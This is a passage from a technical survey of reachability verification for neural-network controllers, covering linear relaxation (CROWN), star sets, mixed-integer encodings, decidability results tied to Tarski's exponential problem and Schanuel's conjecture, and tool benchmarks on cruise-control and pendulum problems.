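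The remaining error comes from bounding each neuron separately. In the real network, only one of the two neurons can be active at a time, and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x. At x = 0.5, for example, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, but the triangles allow values up to 0.75 and 0.25, so both neurons can appear active at once. Adding this equation as a constraint would restore the exact answer, but the triangles cannot express it because each one bounds only a single neuron.

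The slope s of the lower line also affects the result. With s = 0 or s = 1, the same calculation gives [−1, 1]. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which sets s = 1 if u ≥ |l| and s = 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between ReLU and its lower line. On [−1, 1], however, every slope leaves the same area, and the rule gives s = 1, which doubles the width of the result. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient methods to tighten the final bound, which leads to s = 1/2 in the toy loop.

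Approximate star sets avoid the choice by keeping the whole triangle. When a neuron's range crosses zero, the approximate method of Tran and colleagues adds one weight for the neuron's output and adds the triangle's three inequalities to the predicate. The method doesn't split the star, but each such neuron lengthens the star's description, and the verifier must solve linear programs to find the neurons' ranges. For the toy loop, the result is also [−0.5, 0.5].

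### Lines for tanh and the sigmoid

Tanh and the sigmoid are convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. Zhang and colleagues use this shape to choose the lines:

- If the range is entirely positive, the lower line joins the two endpoints of the curve and the upper line is a tangent.
- If the range is entirely negative, the upper line joins the endpoints and the lower line is a tangent.
- If the range crosses zero, the upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve at a point to the right of zero. The lower line starts at the right endpoint and touches the curve to the left of zero.

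A binary search finds the point of contact in the third case. If that point would lie outside the range, the line through both endpoints is a valid bound instead.

For tanh on [−1, 1], the upper line touches the curve at about 0.458, which gives

0.816x − 0.055 ≤ tanh(x) ≤ 0.816x + 0.055

The next state of the second toy loop, x − tanh(x), is therefore 0.184x plus an error between −0.055 and 0.055. This gives a range of about [−0.238, 0.238], which matches the true range exactly because the extreme next states occur at x = −1 and x = 1, where the lines meet the curve. The bounds are looser in between. At x = 0, the true next state is 0, but the lines give bounds of −0.055 and 0.055. The Chebyshev cubic had a smaller error bound of 0.009.

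The lines fit tanh much better than they fit ReLU on this interval. The vertical distance between the two tanh lines is 0.11, while the ReLU triangle is 0.5 high at zero. A ReLU network is therefore not necessarily easier to analyse than a tanh network when the method is approximate.

### Working backwards through the network

CROWN combines the lines for individual neurons into linear bounds on the whole network. Li and colleagues describe the procedure as similar to backpropagation, the method that computes gradients during training. To find an upper bound on an output F, it works from the last layer to the first:

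1. Write F as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each of these outputs with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Insert the formula for the neurons' inputs, Wz + b, and collect the terms. This gives a bound in terms of the previous layer's outputs z.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Find the maximum over the input box by setting each input to its upper end if its coefficient is positive and to its lower end if it is negative.

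A lower bound uses the opposite lines. The advantage over interval arithmetic comes from step 3. If an input raises the output through one neuron and lowers it through another, the two effects partly cancel when the verifier collects the terms. Interval arithmetic misses this cancellation because it first computes a separate range for each neuron.

Step 2 requires a range for every neuron's input. CROWN finds these ranges by applying the same procedure to each neuron in turn, starting with the first layer. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as m²n³, whereas exact analysis can take exponential time.

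Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on image classifiers, where the task was to prove that small changes to an image cannot alter its classification. On a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons, CROWN took 3.6 seconds per image. The largest change it certified averaged 0.0100 per pixel, compared with 0.0082 for Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives both lines the same slope. Tanh networks took between 18% and 40% longer than ReLU networks of the same size, so supporting smooth activations adds little computation.

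### From the network to the closed loop

For a linear plant, x' = Ax + Bu, bounds on the command lead directly to bounds on the next state. In *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Everett, Habibi and How (2021) bound the next state in one direction at a time. They replace each command with its upper line if raising the command moves the state further in that direction, and with its lower line otherwise. This gives a linear function of the current state, which a linear program maximizes over the current set. The method also allows for bounded sensor noise and disturbances.

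This method gives looser individual bounds than the semidefinite programming method Reach-SDP, which solves a harder optimisation problem. But it is so much faster that Everett and colleagues could divide the initial set into parts and bound each part separately. This reduced conservatism by a factor of ten compared with Reach-SDP, in half the computation time.

In discrete time, linear relaxation can cover nonlinear plants too. Li and colleagues treat the plant and network as one computation graph, in which each node is a simple operation. For a product xy with x ≥ a and y ≥ b, for example, the inequality (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0 gives the lower bound

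xy ≥ bx + ay − ab

The other ends of the ranges give another lower bound and two upper bounds. Sine and cosine also have linear bounds, so the backward procedure can run through the plant as well as the network.

A plant described by differential equations needs a flowpipe. Tools that combine CROWN with Taylor models generally repeat these steps at every control period:

1. Find a box that contains the Taylor model of the current states.
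2. Use CROWN to compute linear bounds on the command over this box.
3. Insert the Taylor model into the linear bounds, which makes the command a polynomial plus an interval.
4. Follow the plant's motion with the command held constant until the next control time.

In the second toy loop, step 2 gives u = −0.816x plus an error in [−0.055, 0.055], which is already a linear Taylor model.

CROWN-Reach pairs CROWN with Flow*, and published descriptions differ on how much information passes between the two. Sasaki and colleagues, whose report includes the developers' own description, state that the tool combines the linear bounds and Taylor models symbolically. Shen and Chou list it among tools that typically convert Taylor models to intervals before applying CROWN. Both may be accurate, because step 1 drops the relations between state variables while step 3 keeps the link between state and command.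 The developers are still preparing a paper on the algorithm.

Shen and Chou avoid the loss in step 1. They write the state as c + Az + r, where z ranges over a box and r over the error interval, and add this formula to the network as an extra first layer. CROWN then bounds the command in terms of z and r, which preserves the relations between state variables. They also require the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so the result is again a linear polynomial plus an interval, which the plant analysis can use directly.

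### Recovering precision by splitting

The lines fit better on narrower ranges. In the first toy loop, splitting the initial set at zero removes the whole error, because neither neuron's input crosses zero on either half.

The best place to split is usually unknown. If one part is [−h, h], both neurons still cross zero there, and the next state lies in [−h/2, h/2]. Further splitting makes this interval as small as necessary but may never reduce it to zero. Given enough time, splitting inputs can prove any requirement on a ReLU network that holds with some margin, but it may run forever if the worst case lies exactly on the limit.

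Li and colleagues describe two ways to choose which side of the box to cut next. The simpler one halves the longest side. The other multiplies the length of each side by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and cuts the side with the largest product. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of parts of the box at once.

In a test by Shen and Chou, dividing the initial set into eight parts reduced the volume of the computed sets from 91.9 to 27.6 and raised the running time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Splitting helped less with a ten-joint robot arm, which has 40 state variables, because even 512 parts cannot narrow the range of every one. The computed range of the arm's tip in one direction was 1.23 wide without splitting, 0.98 with 64 parts and 0.90 with 512. The range across 100,000 simulations was 0.63 wide, so the true width is at least that.

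The alternative is to split a neuron's range at zero and treat its on and off cases separately. Each case adds a condition on the input, which the verifier has to take into account. The toy loop shows why. Splitting both neurons gives four cases:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | x' | Range if x is anywhere in [−1, 1] | States that meet both conditions | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 | {0} | x ≥ 0 | {0} |
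| off | on | 0 | {0} | x ≤ 0 | {0} |
| on | on | −x | [−1, 1] | x = 0 | {0} |
| off | off | x | [−1, 1] | x = 0 | {0} |

Without the conditions, the last two cases make the result [−1, 1], which is worse than before the split. Basic CROWN has this problem because it computes its bounds over the whole input box. As Akinwande and colleagues explain, β-CROWN solves it by adding the conditions to the bound with multipliers β ≥ 0. In the third case, x ≥ 0, so −x ≤ −x + βx. With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0 for every x in the box, which is the exact upper bound.

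Neuron splitting makes the method complete for ReLU networks if the verifier can split every neuron that crosses zero and fully enforces the conditions in each case. The search ends because the neurons have finitely many combinations of on and off, and the network is linear in each one. The same holds for a closed loop with a linear plant if the verifier bounds all the time steps together. If it instead puts a new box around the states after each step, the error from that box remains even when every neuron is fixed as on or off. The argument does not extend to tanh neurons or nonlinear plants, because splitting does not make them exactly linear.

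### Using many lines instead of two

A verifier can also approximate a curve closely with many short linear pieces and then solve the resulting piecewise linear problem exactly. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) do this for the plant in *OVERT*. They assume a discrete-time model and a controller with ReLU or other piecewise linear activations, so only the plant needs approximating.

OVERT first breaks the plant's equations into simple steps. For example, sin(x² + y − log z) becomes

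- a = x²
- b = log z
- c = a + y − b
- d = sin c

The third equation is linear and stays as it is. Each of the others involves a nonlinear function of one variable, which OVERT encloses between piecewise linear upper and lower bounds. To give every nonlinear function a single input, OVERT rewrites products as xy = exp(log x + log y), after shifting and scaling the variables so that the logarithms are defined.

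The plant and controller now consist only of piecewise linear relations. Sidrane and colleagues copy these relations for each time step and use a mixed-integer solver to search for a run that breaks the requirement. If no such run exists, the original loop is also safe. Any run the solver finds may be spurious, because the enclosure allows some motions that the real plant cannot make. More pieces make spurious runs less likely but give the solver more cases to consider.

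This approach keeps the relations between variables over several time steps, which avoids the wrapping error from computing a new set at every step. OVERT can combine this symbolic approach with explicitly computed reachable sets to keep long horizons manageable.

### Mixed-integer programming against Verisig

The same idea works for sigmoid controllers. If each piece has width w and the curve's second derivative is at most M in magnitude, the line through a piece's endpoints stays within Mw²/8 of the curve on that piece. For the sigmoid, M is about 0.096, so with 100 equal pieces on [−5, 5] the error is at most about 0.00012.

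Ivanov and colleagues compared this mixed-integer encoding with Verisig in timing tests on isolated networks of up to ten layers, which they trained for the Mountain Car problem. Both methods had to compute the range of possible commands for a car at rest at a position between −0.52 and −0.5. To give the methods similar approximation errors, Ivanov and colleagues used about 100 linear pieces per sigmoid. Each piece has a variable that must be 0 or 1, and exactly one of a neuron's variables must be 1. A ReLU neuron needs only one such variable, so a sigmoid network of the same size is much harder for the solver.

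The mixed-integer method was faster on small networks and on large ones with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, so Verisig was faster on large, deep networks. The mixed-integer times were also less predictable. With 64 neurons per layer, the nine-layer network took much less time than the eight-layer one, probably because the solver found a shortcut in that problem. Ivanov and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the method's fast results.

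The tests did not include a plant, so they do not show which method would be faster on a closed loop. The result is still relevant to methods that copy the loop for every time step, because ten copies of a three-layer controller contain 30 layers. The result is not evidence against linear relaxation, which uses two lines per neuron and no 0-or-1 variables.

### Combining the two approaches

*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) presents OvertPoly, a successor to OVERT that also uses mixed-integer programming for both plant and controller. It encloses functions of several variables by computing upper and lower bounds at grid points and connecting them with flat pieces. Akinwande and colleagues argue that such methods are precise but do not scale to large networks, while methods that pass sets from step to step scale better but lose too much precision.

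The tool CLIPPER therefore combines OvertPoly's enclosures of the plant with linear relaxation. On each box of states, it replaces the many flat pieces with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. For the lower bound, it can take any slope a and choose the highest offset b for which a·p + b stays at or below the enclosure's lower bound at every grid point p. Every slope gives a valid bound, so CLIPPER can optimise the slopes for tightness, as α-CROWN does for ReLU.

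CLIPPER then propagates linear bounds through all time steps together. If the result is inconclusive, it splits a neuron or the range of a state variable at some time step. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools. Splitting a state's range brings the bounds closer to OvertPoly's enclosure of the plant, but reducing any gap between that enclosure and the true function requires a finer grid.

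## What can be decided in principle

Exact stars can settle any safety question about a ReLU controller with a linear plant over a fixed number of steps, given enough time and memory. Every method for sigmoid and tanh controllers can return "unknown". This difference could come from the limits of current tools or from the mathematics itself. Computability theory, the study of what algorithms can do with unlimited time, helps determine which. A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance correctly after finitely many steps. For verification, this means a sound and complete verifier exists, however slow.

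### A ReLU network on its own

An algorithm can always decide whether a ReLU network with rational weights has an allowed input that leads to a bad output, provided that linear constraints describe both the allowed inputs and the bad outputs. Each neuron is either on or off, so a network with N neurons has at most 2^N combinations. For each combination, a linear program either finds an allowed input that leads to a bad output or shows that there is none. The problem is therefore decidable, because checking every combination takes finitely many steps.

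It also belongs to NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof lists whether each neuron is on or off, and a single linear program checks it. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one.

To show that network verification is this hard, it is enough to translate a known NP-complete problem into it. Satisfiability is a convenient choice. It asks for a way to make some variables true and others false so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", holds. The network gets one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The example clause becomes the output

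1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

For inputs of 0 and 1, this output is 0 when a and b are false and c is true, the only assignment that makes the clause false, and 1 otherwise. Fractional inputs such as a = b = 0.5 and c = 1 can also give 1, so the network checks each variable x with a second kind of output, x − ReLU(2x − 1). This equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so it is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. If a "bad" output is one where every clause gives 1 and every variable's check gives 0, then an input that produces a bad output exists exactly when all the clauses can be true at once.

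*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier proofs that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete even for simple specifications, and mentions restricted classes of these networks for which it takes only polynomial time. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with the best tools' strong results in VNN-COMP.

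### A fixed number of steps

With a linear plant, k control steps unroll into one larger piecewise linear problem with k copies of the network and kN neurons in total. A list of on and off values for the neurons in all the copies is still a short proof of a violation, so the problem stays in NP. These loops can therefore be verified exactly, and the star method is one way to do it.

The restriction to linear plants, however, comes from the method. Alfred Tarski proved that the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order is decidable, which means an algorithm can determine the truth of any statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". The on and off conditions of a ReLU neuron can be written this way. So can the statement "some allowed initial state leads to an unsafe state within ten steps" for a discrete-time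 plant such as x' = x + u − x³. The question is therefore decidable even though no finite collection of stars represents the reachable set. General algorithms for such statements scale too badly to give a practical verifier.

### Tarski's exponential function problem

The sigmoid and tanh contain exponentials, which Tarski's theorem does not cover. Tarski asked whether the theory of the real numbers remains decidable after adding the function exp. This question, known as Tarski's exponential function problem, has been open since the 1950s.

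Isac and colleagues prove that a sound and complete verifier exists for all neural networks whose activation functions can be ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh or NLReLU if and only if the theory of the reals with exp is decidable. NLReLU is a less common activation function, defined as τ(z) = ln(ReLU(z) + 1).

One direction is short. Suppose an algorithm can decide statements with exp. A neuron with input x and sigmoid output y satisfies

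(exp(x) + 1) · y = exp(x)

and tanh and NLReLU have similar equations. Writing one equation for each neuron and adding the constraints on inputs and outputs turns the verification question into a statement about the reals with exp. The algorithm can then decide it.

The other direction starts from a verifier and uses it to decide statements with exp. Networks multiply variables only by fixed weights, so the proof first has to build multiplication and exponentials out of neurons. It does this with the logarithm:

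1. For x ≥ 1, ln(x) = τ(x − 1), which is a single NLReLU neuron.
2. For x between 0 and 1, ln(x) = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + τ(x). To get the inverse σ⁻¹(x), the query adds a new variable a and requires σ(a) = x. The inverse of tanh works the same way.
3. For positive a and b, the product c = ab is the number with ln(c) = ln(a) + ln(b). Other signs need only a case distinction.
4. With products and logarithms available, a query can express y = exp(1/(1 + x²)) as ln(y) · (1 + x²) = 1.

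Step 4 uses the function exp(1/(1 + x²)) to get around a problem with quantifiers. A verification query can only express that values *exist* which satisfy some conditions, while Tarski's question also covers statements with "for all". Every statement with exp has an equivalent that uses only "there exists", but Isac and colleagues knew of no general procedure for finding it. The logicians Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had found such a procedure for exp(1/(1 + x²)) and had shown that deciding statements with this function is enough to decide statements with exp.

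The second direction of the proof requires NLReLU, which hardly any controller uses. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh neurons, the proof therefore shows that a positive answer to Tarski's question would give a complete verifier, but not that a negative answer would rule one out. Isac and colleagues list removing NLReLU as future work. They knew of no algorithm guaranteed to terminate with a correct answer for smooth networks.

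The result does not make any particular tanh controller impossible to verify. In the second toy loop, for example, two straight lines are enough to prove that the next state stays below 1.5. It is not known whether a single algorithm can settle every case, including those where a command exactly equals its limit.

### Schanuel's conjecture

It is difficult to decide whether two expressions with exponentials are exactly equal, because computing their digits will eventually reveal any difference but will never end if they are equal. An algorithm needs another way to recognise equality, and Schanuel's conjecture, if true, would supply one.

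*Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026), a paper on graph neural networks, gives the formal statement. Take complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ that are linearly independent over the rationals, which means that no combination of them with rational coefficients is zero unless all the coefficients are. Then among the 2n numbers

z₁, …, zₙ, exp(z₁), …, exp(zₙ)

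there are at least n that satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients, apart from the trivial equation 0 = 0. Mathematicians have proved the case where all the z's are algebraic, meaning that each is a root of a nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. This is the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem.

For example, if z₁ = 1 and z₂ = πi, the four numbers are 1, πi, e and −1. Two of these are rational, so the conjecture implies that πi and e satisfy no polynomial equation together, and hence neither do π and e. More generally, exponentials would satisfy only the equations that follow from algebra and rules such as exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b). An algorithm could then compute digits and search for an algebraic derivation at the same time, and one of the two would eventually succeed.

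Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the real numbers with exp are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) derives this from a simple list of axioms. Besides the rules for an ordered field with an exponential function, the axioms require that exp is its own derivative and that every nonempty bounded set definable by a formula has a least upper bound. If the conjecture holds, these axioms prove or disprove every statement. An algorithm can therefore decide any statement by generating proofs until it finds one for the statement or its negation.

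All of these axioms are true of the real numbers, so such an algorithm would be sound even if Schanuel's conjecture were false. Only the guarantee that it finishes depends on the conjecture. The survey *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*, by Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues, covers algorithms that rely on the conjecture for termination, for correctness or for both.

Schanuel's conjecture and the decidability of the reals with exp both appear to be still open. In November 2026, Iizuka and Konomi still had to assume a special case of the "weak" Schanuel conjecture, a consequence of the full conjecture that concerns logarithms, in *Algebraic independence of regulators of number fields* (2026). In September, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) described the decidability of the reals with exp as a conjecture. AI systems settled many old problems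 in 2026, but the decidability question is not among the nine logic and computability results in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of proofs by an internal OpenAI model.

### Networks with one hidden layer

Ivanov and colleagues had already shown in their Verisig paper that, if Schanuel's conjecture holds, verification is decidable for sigmoid networks of any depth with rational weights and offsets, provided that polynomial conditions describe the allowed inputs and the required outputs. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, any tanh network can be rewritten as a sigmoid network with different weights, so the result also applies to tanh networks.

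They also prove a theorem that does not depend on the conjecture. It applies to sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, where each input xⱼ lies in an interval [αⱼ, βⱼ] and the requirement on the outputs is a polynomial condition. Let d be the product of the denominators of all the first-layer weights. Verification is decidable if the following numbers are all rational:

- exp(bᵢ) for the offset bᵢ of each hidden neuron
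- exp(αⱼ/d) and exp(βⱼ/d) for the bounds of each input

The proof removes the exponentials by a change of variables. Take one neuron, σ(x/2 + ln 3), with x between 0 and 2 ln 2. Here d = 2, and the three numbers are 3, 1 and 2. Setting w = exp(−x/2) gives

σ(x/2 + ln 3) = 1/(1 + w/3) = 3/(3 + w), with w between 1/2 and 1

The output is now a fraction of polynomials with rational coefficients, so Tarski's original theorem applies. The output ranges from 3/4 to 6/7.

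Ordinary networks do not meet these assumptions, which Ivanov and colleagues call mild. By the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, exp(b) is irrational for every rational b except 0. A network with a nonzero rational offset therefore fails the first condition, and an input range such as [−1, 1] fails the second. An engineer can meet the second condition by widening the range slightly. For d = 1, the range from −ln(2.7183) to ln(2.7183), or about ±1.000007, meets the condition and contains [−1, 1]. Changing the offsets in the same way gives a slightly different network, so the proof would need an error bound to cover the original.

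The theorem is also limited to a single use of the controller. In a second hidden layer, the outputs of the first layer appear inside new exponentials, which the change of variables does not remove. The same happens at the second step of a control loop, even if the controller has just one hidden layer. The theorem covers only conditions on the command. Even a requirement on the next state x − tanh(x) falls outside it, because x appears both inside and outside the exponential.

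### Why polynomial sets cannot be exact

Today's tools use set representations such as polynomial zonotopes. Xie and Alanwar give a short argument that no polynomial zonotope can equal the graph of a sigmoid, the set of points (x, σ(x)) for x in some interval.

A polynomial zonotope is the image of a box under a polynomial map, so by the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem it is semialgebraic, which means that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, joined by "and" and "or", describe it. If the graph of the sigmoid were semialgebraic, some nonzero polynomial P would satisfy P(x, σ(x)) = 0 along a stretch of the curve. Since exp(−x) = (1 − σ(x))/σ(x), the exponential function would then satisfy a polynomial equation too, of the form

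p₀(x) + p₁(x)·exp(x) + … + pₘ(x)·exp(mx) = 0

where the p's are polynomials and pₘ is not zero. An equation of this kind that holds on an interval holds for every x. But for large x the last term outgrows all the others, so the sum cannot stay at zero.

Splitting the set into finitely many pieces does not help, because a finite union of semialgebraic sets is also semialgebraic. Stars and polynomial zonotopes therefore have to approximate smooth networks, whatever the degree or number of pieces. By contrast, the graph of ReLU on [−1, 1] is two line segments, which two stars represent exactly.

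This still leaves Tarski's question open. A verifier can keep the sigmoid in its description of a set instead of replacing it with polynomials, as Verisig does when it translates a network exactly into a hybrid system.

### Allowing a small error

The difference between ReLU and smooth networks largely disappears once the verifier may make a small error. Suppose the bad outputs of a network F are those with F(x) ≥ 0, and the tolerance is ε. A verifier can replace each sigmoid with enough short linear pieces that the new network G stays within ε/2 of F everywhere. It then solves the piecewise linear problem exactly:

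- If G(x) < −ε/2 for every allowed input, then F(x) < 0 everywhere and the network is safe.
- If G(x) ≥ −ε/2 for some input, then F(x) ≥ −ε there, so the network comes within ε of a bad output or reaches one.

The second answer covers both real violations and near misses, so the verifier does not have to recognise exact equality. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that the problem with this tolerance is NP-complete for networks with any Lipschitz-continuous activation function, which includes ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh. By this classification, smooth networks are no harder to verify than ReLU networks.

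The NP-complete version concerns a single output and a single threshold. Isac and colleagues extend it by showing that any combination of linear conditions on the outputs reduces to this form. For example, to require both y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0, they add neurons that compute −ReLU(−y₁) − ReLU(−y₂), which is 0 if both conditions hold and negative otherwise. The network grows only in proportion to the length of the specification. The tolerance applies to the enlarged network's final output, and they leave open how this tolerance relates to allowing a small error at every neuron.

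### Delta-decidability

A similar result covers the plant as well. Ivanov and colleagues point out that Verisig's translation makes the reachability problem δ-decidable, meaning it is decidable if all constraints may be relaxed by a small rational number δ. The result holds over a bounded time and a bounded number of jumps, for hybrid systems whose dynamics an algorithm can compute to any desired precision. These dynamics can include sines, exponentials and the solutions of many differential equations.

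A δ-complete tool such as dReach returns either "safe", meaning that the original system cannot reach an unsafe state, or "δ-unsafe", meaning that the relaxed system can reach one. After a "δ-unsafe" verdict, the original system may be unsafe too, or it may be safe by a margin so small that the relaxation removes it.

For example, the largest state after one step of the second toy loop is about 0.2384. For simplicity, suppose only the condition for unsafe states is relaxed.

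| Unsafe states | δ | Relaxed condition | Is the loop safe? | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x' ≥ 0.23 | 0.001 | x' ≥ 0.229 | no | δ-unsafe |
| x' ≥ 0.24 | 0.01 | x' ≥ 0.23 | yes | safe or δ-unsafe |
| x' ≥ 0.24 | 0.001 | x' ≥ 0.239 | yes | safe |

In the second row both verdicts are correct, and the tool may return either. A smaller δ leaves only one correct verdict. If the unsafe states were instead those strictly above 1 − tanh(1), the exact maximum, the loop would be safe, but both verdicts would stay correct because the relaxed condition would be met for every positive δ.

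A "δ-unsafe" verdict is more informative than "unknown" because it means that changing the model by δ is enough to make the system fail. If the engineer's model of the plant is less accurate than δ, the design needs more margin whether or not the model itself is safe. In practice, the undecided borderline cases therefore matter less than running time, which δ-decidability does not limit.

### Unbounded time

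All the positive results so far concern a limited time or number of steps. Without such a limit, verification is undecidable in general, even for piecewise linear loops. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon proved in *Computability with Low-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (1994) that repeating a piecewise linear map in two dimensions can carry out any computation. Since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program eventually stops, none can decide whether repeating an arbitrary map of this kind eventually leads to a given region.

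The construction stores a computer's memory in the digits of the state. Two stacks of bits and a finite list of instructions are enough to imitate any computer. A stack with the bits b₁, b₂, b₃, … from top to bottom becomes the number

s = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/16 + (2b₃ + 1)/64 + …

The stack 1, 0 is encoded as s = 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. The top bit is 1 if s is at least 3/4, and 0 if s lies between 1/4 and 1/2. Removing a top bit b changes s to 4s − (2b + 1). In the example, this gives 0.25, which encodes the stack with the single bit 0. Adding a bit b on top changes s to s/4 + (2b + 1)/4. Each operation is linear once the top bit is known, so every instruction is one linear piece of the map. One of the two coordinates can also store the number of the current instruction as an added multiple of 2. The program stops exactly when the state enters the region for the "stop" instruction.

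A control loop can also implement such a map. The codes for different top bits and instructions have gaps between them, so the map's pieces can be joined into one continuous piecewise linear function F. A ReLU network can represent F(x) − x exactly. If this network is the controller and the plant is x' = x + u, the next state is F(x).

The theorem holds even with rational coefficients, a bounded region and a single known initial state, but it assumes exact arithmetic and an unlimited number of steps. A verifier that simulates the loop exactly will eventually find any violation, but if there is none, there is no general way to determine when to stop. The same problem arises with smooth networks. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that recurrent networks, which feed their own outputs back in as a control loop does, can also carry out any computation when their activations are sigmoidal.

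As with Tarski's question, undecidability means that no single algorithm can decide every loop, but a proof for a particular loop can still be possible. The second toy loop maps [−1, 1] into about [−0.238, 0.238], so analyzing a single step proves that a state that starts in [−1, 1] never leaves it.

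## Which plants and specifications each method can handle

Exact analysis works for ReLU controllers with linear plants, while the approximate methods also accept smooth activation functions and nonlinear plants. For tools that compute reachable sets, greater generality largely requires giving up exactness. Another approach covers nonlinear plants and unlimited time by proving a fact about the plant separately, so the verifier only has to check the network.

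### What the tools cover

According to Tran and colleagues, NNV's exact closed-loop analysis requires a discrete-time linear plant and a network with ReLU or satlin activations (satlin is a ramp that is flat below 0 and above 1). They say the approximate mode also handles sigmoid and tanh networks, as well as nonlinear and continuous-time plants.

Later exact methods are also limited to linear plants. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) computes the exact set of next states for a ReLU controller and a discrete-time linear plant. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) also treats linear plants and represents a network with n neurons compactly, as a single set with 4n continuous variables, n binary variables and 3n constraints.

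*NNV 2.0* (Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues) describes progress on new kinds of networks and on scalability. Exact stars are limited to linear or piecewise linear plants by the shape of the sets, so an update cannot remove this restriction.

| Tool | Activation functions | Plant | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV, exact mode | ReLU, satlin | linear | discrete | exact |
| Hybrid zonotopes | ReLU | linear | discrete | exact |
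| NNV, approximate mode | ReLU, satlin, sigmoid, tanh | linear or nonlinear | discrete or continuous | over-approximation |
| OVERT | ReLU and other piecewise linear functions | nonlinear | discrete | over-approximation |
| Verisig | sigmoid, tanh | nonlinear, with mode switches | discrete or continuous | over-approximation |
| ReachNN | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | nonlinear | continuous | over-approximation |
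| CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | nonlinear | continuous | over-approximation |
| immrax | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | nonlinear | continuous, without sample-and-hold | over-approximation |

NNV and OVERT can analyse a ReLU controller with a nonlinear plant because they approximate the plant's motion, so the wider choice of plants does not come from smooth activation functions.

### Cruise control with and without drag

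Tran and colleagues analysed the same ReLU cruise controller with two plant models. Their scenario is harsher than the one in the 2026 competition, but the safety requirement is the same. The lead car starts between positions 90 and 92 and brakes with a command of −5. The controlled car starts between positions 30 and 31, at 30 to 30.5 m/s, so the initial distance is 59 to 62 metres.

The nonlinear model uses the equations from the competition, with drag of 0.0001v² on each car. For the linear model, Tran and colleagues set the drag to zero and converted the equations to 0.1-second steps, holding the command constant during each step. Because the plant is linear, this conversion is exact at the sampling instants, but a proof about the converted model does not cover the times between them.

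| Lead car's initial speed (m/s) | Linear, discrete time | Time | Nonlinear, continuous time | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 30 | safe | 9.6 s | unsafe | 347 s |
| 28 to 29 | safe | 9.5 s | unsafe | 278 s |
| 27 to 28 | safe | 9.8 s | unsafe | 290 s |
| 26 to 27 | unsafe | 17.8 s | unsafe | 316 s |
| 25 to 26 | unsafe | 19.2 s | unsafe | 306 s |
| 24 to 25 | unsafe | 18.1 s | unsafe | 372 s |

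NNV produced these results with approximate stars. "Unsafe" means that one of up to 1,000 random simulations broke the requirement, so conservatism did not cause the unsafe verdicts. Exact stars would have given the same six verdicts for the linear plant, but they would not have shown that the first three change with the other model.

Tran and colleagues attribute the change to drag, because the controller was trained on the linear model, but the drag is very small. At 30 m/s the drag term is 0.09, and because the equation also contains −2a, it lowers the acceleration by at most 0.045 m/s². For the same commands, this changes a car's position by less than 0.6 metres in five seconds. Drag also slows both cars, which partly cancels its effect on the distance between them.

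Half a metre should not undo the linear loop's proof for 29 to 30 m/s, because that loop was safe even with a lead car starting at 27 m/s, which after two seconds is four metres further back than one starting at 29 m/s. Something else in the nonlinear model or its simulation may have contributed, and running the continuous model with zero drag would help to check this. In the competition's milder scenario, all four tools proved a cruise controller safe with the same drag coefficient.

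A proof for one model does not carry over to another, even if the two look almost identical. An engineer could cover both by treating the drag coefficient as uncertain, but the product of that coefficient and v² makes the plant nonlinear, which rules out the exact star method.

### Held commands and continuous feedback

The timing of the controller's commands can also change the verdict. One of the competition problems described by Sasaki and colleagues is a pendulum with angle θ from the upright position and a motor torque T:

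d²θ/dt² = 2 sin θ + 8T

The pendulum starts with θ between 1 and 1.175 radians and an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2. The controller has to bring θ into [0, 1] within half a second and keep it there for another half second. It updates the torque every 0.05 seconds.

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the pendulum is within the safe range after half a second. The fourth tool, immrax, which supports only continuous feedback, found a counterexample in which the pendulum started from the largest angle and velocity and was still outside the range at that time.

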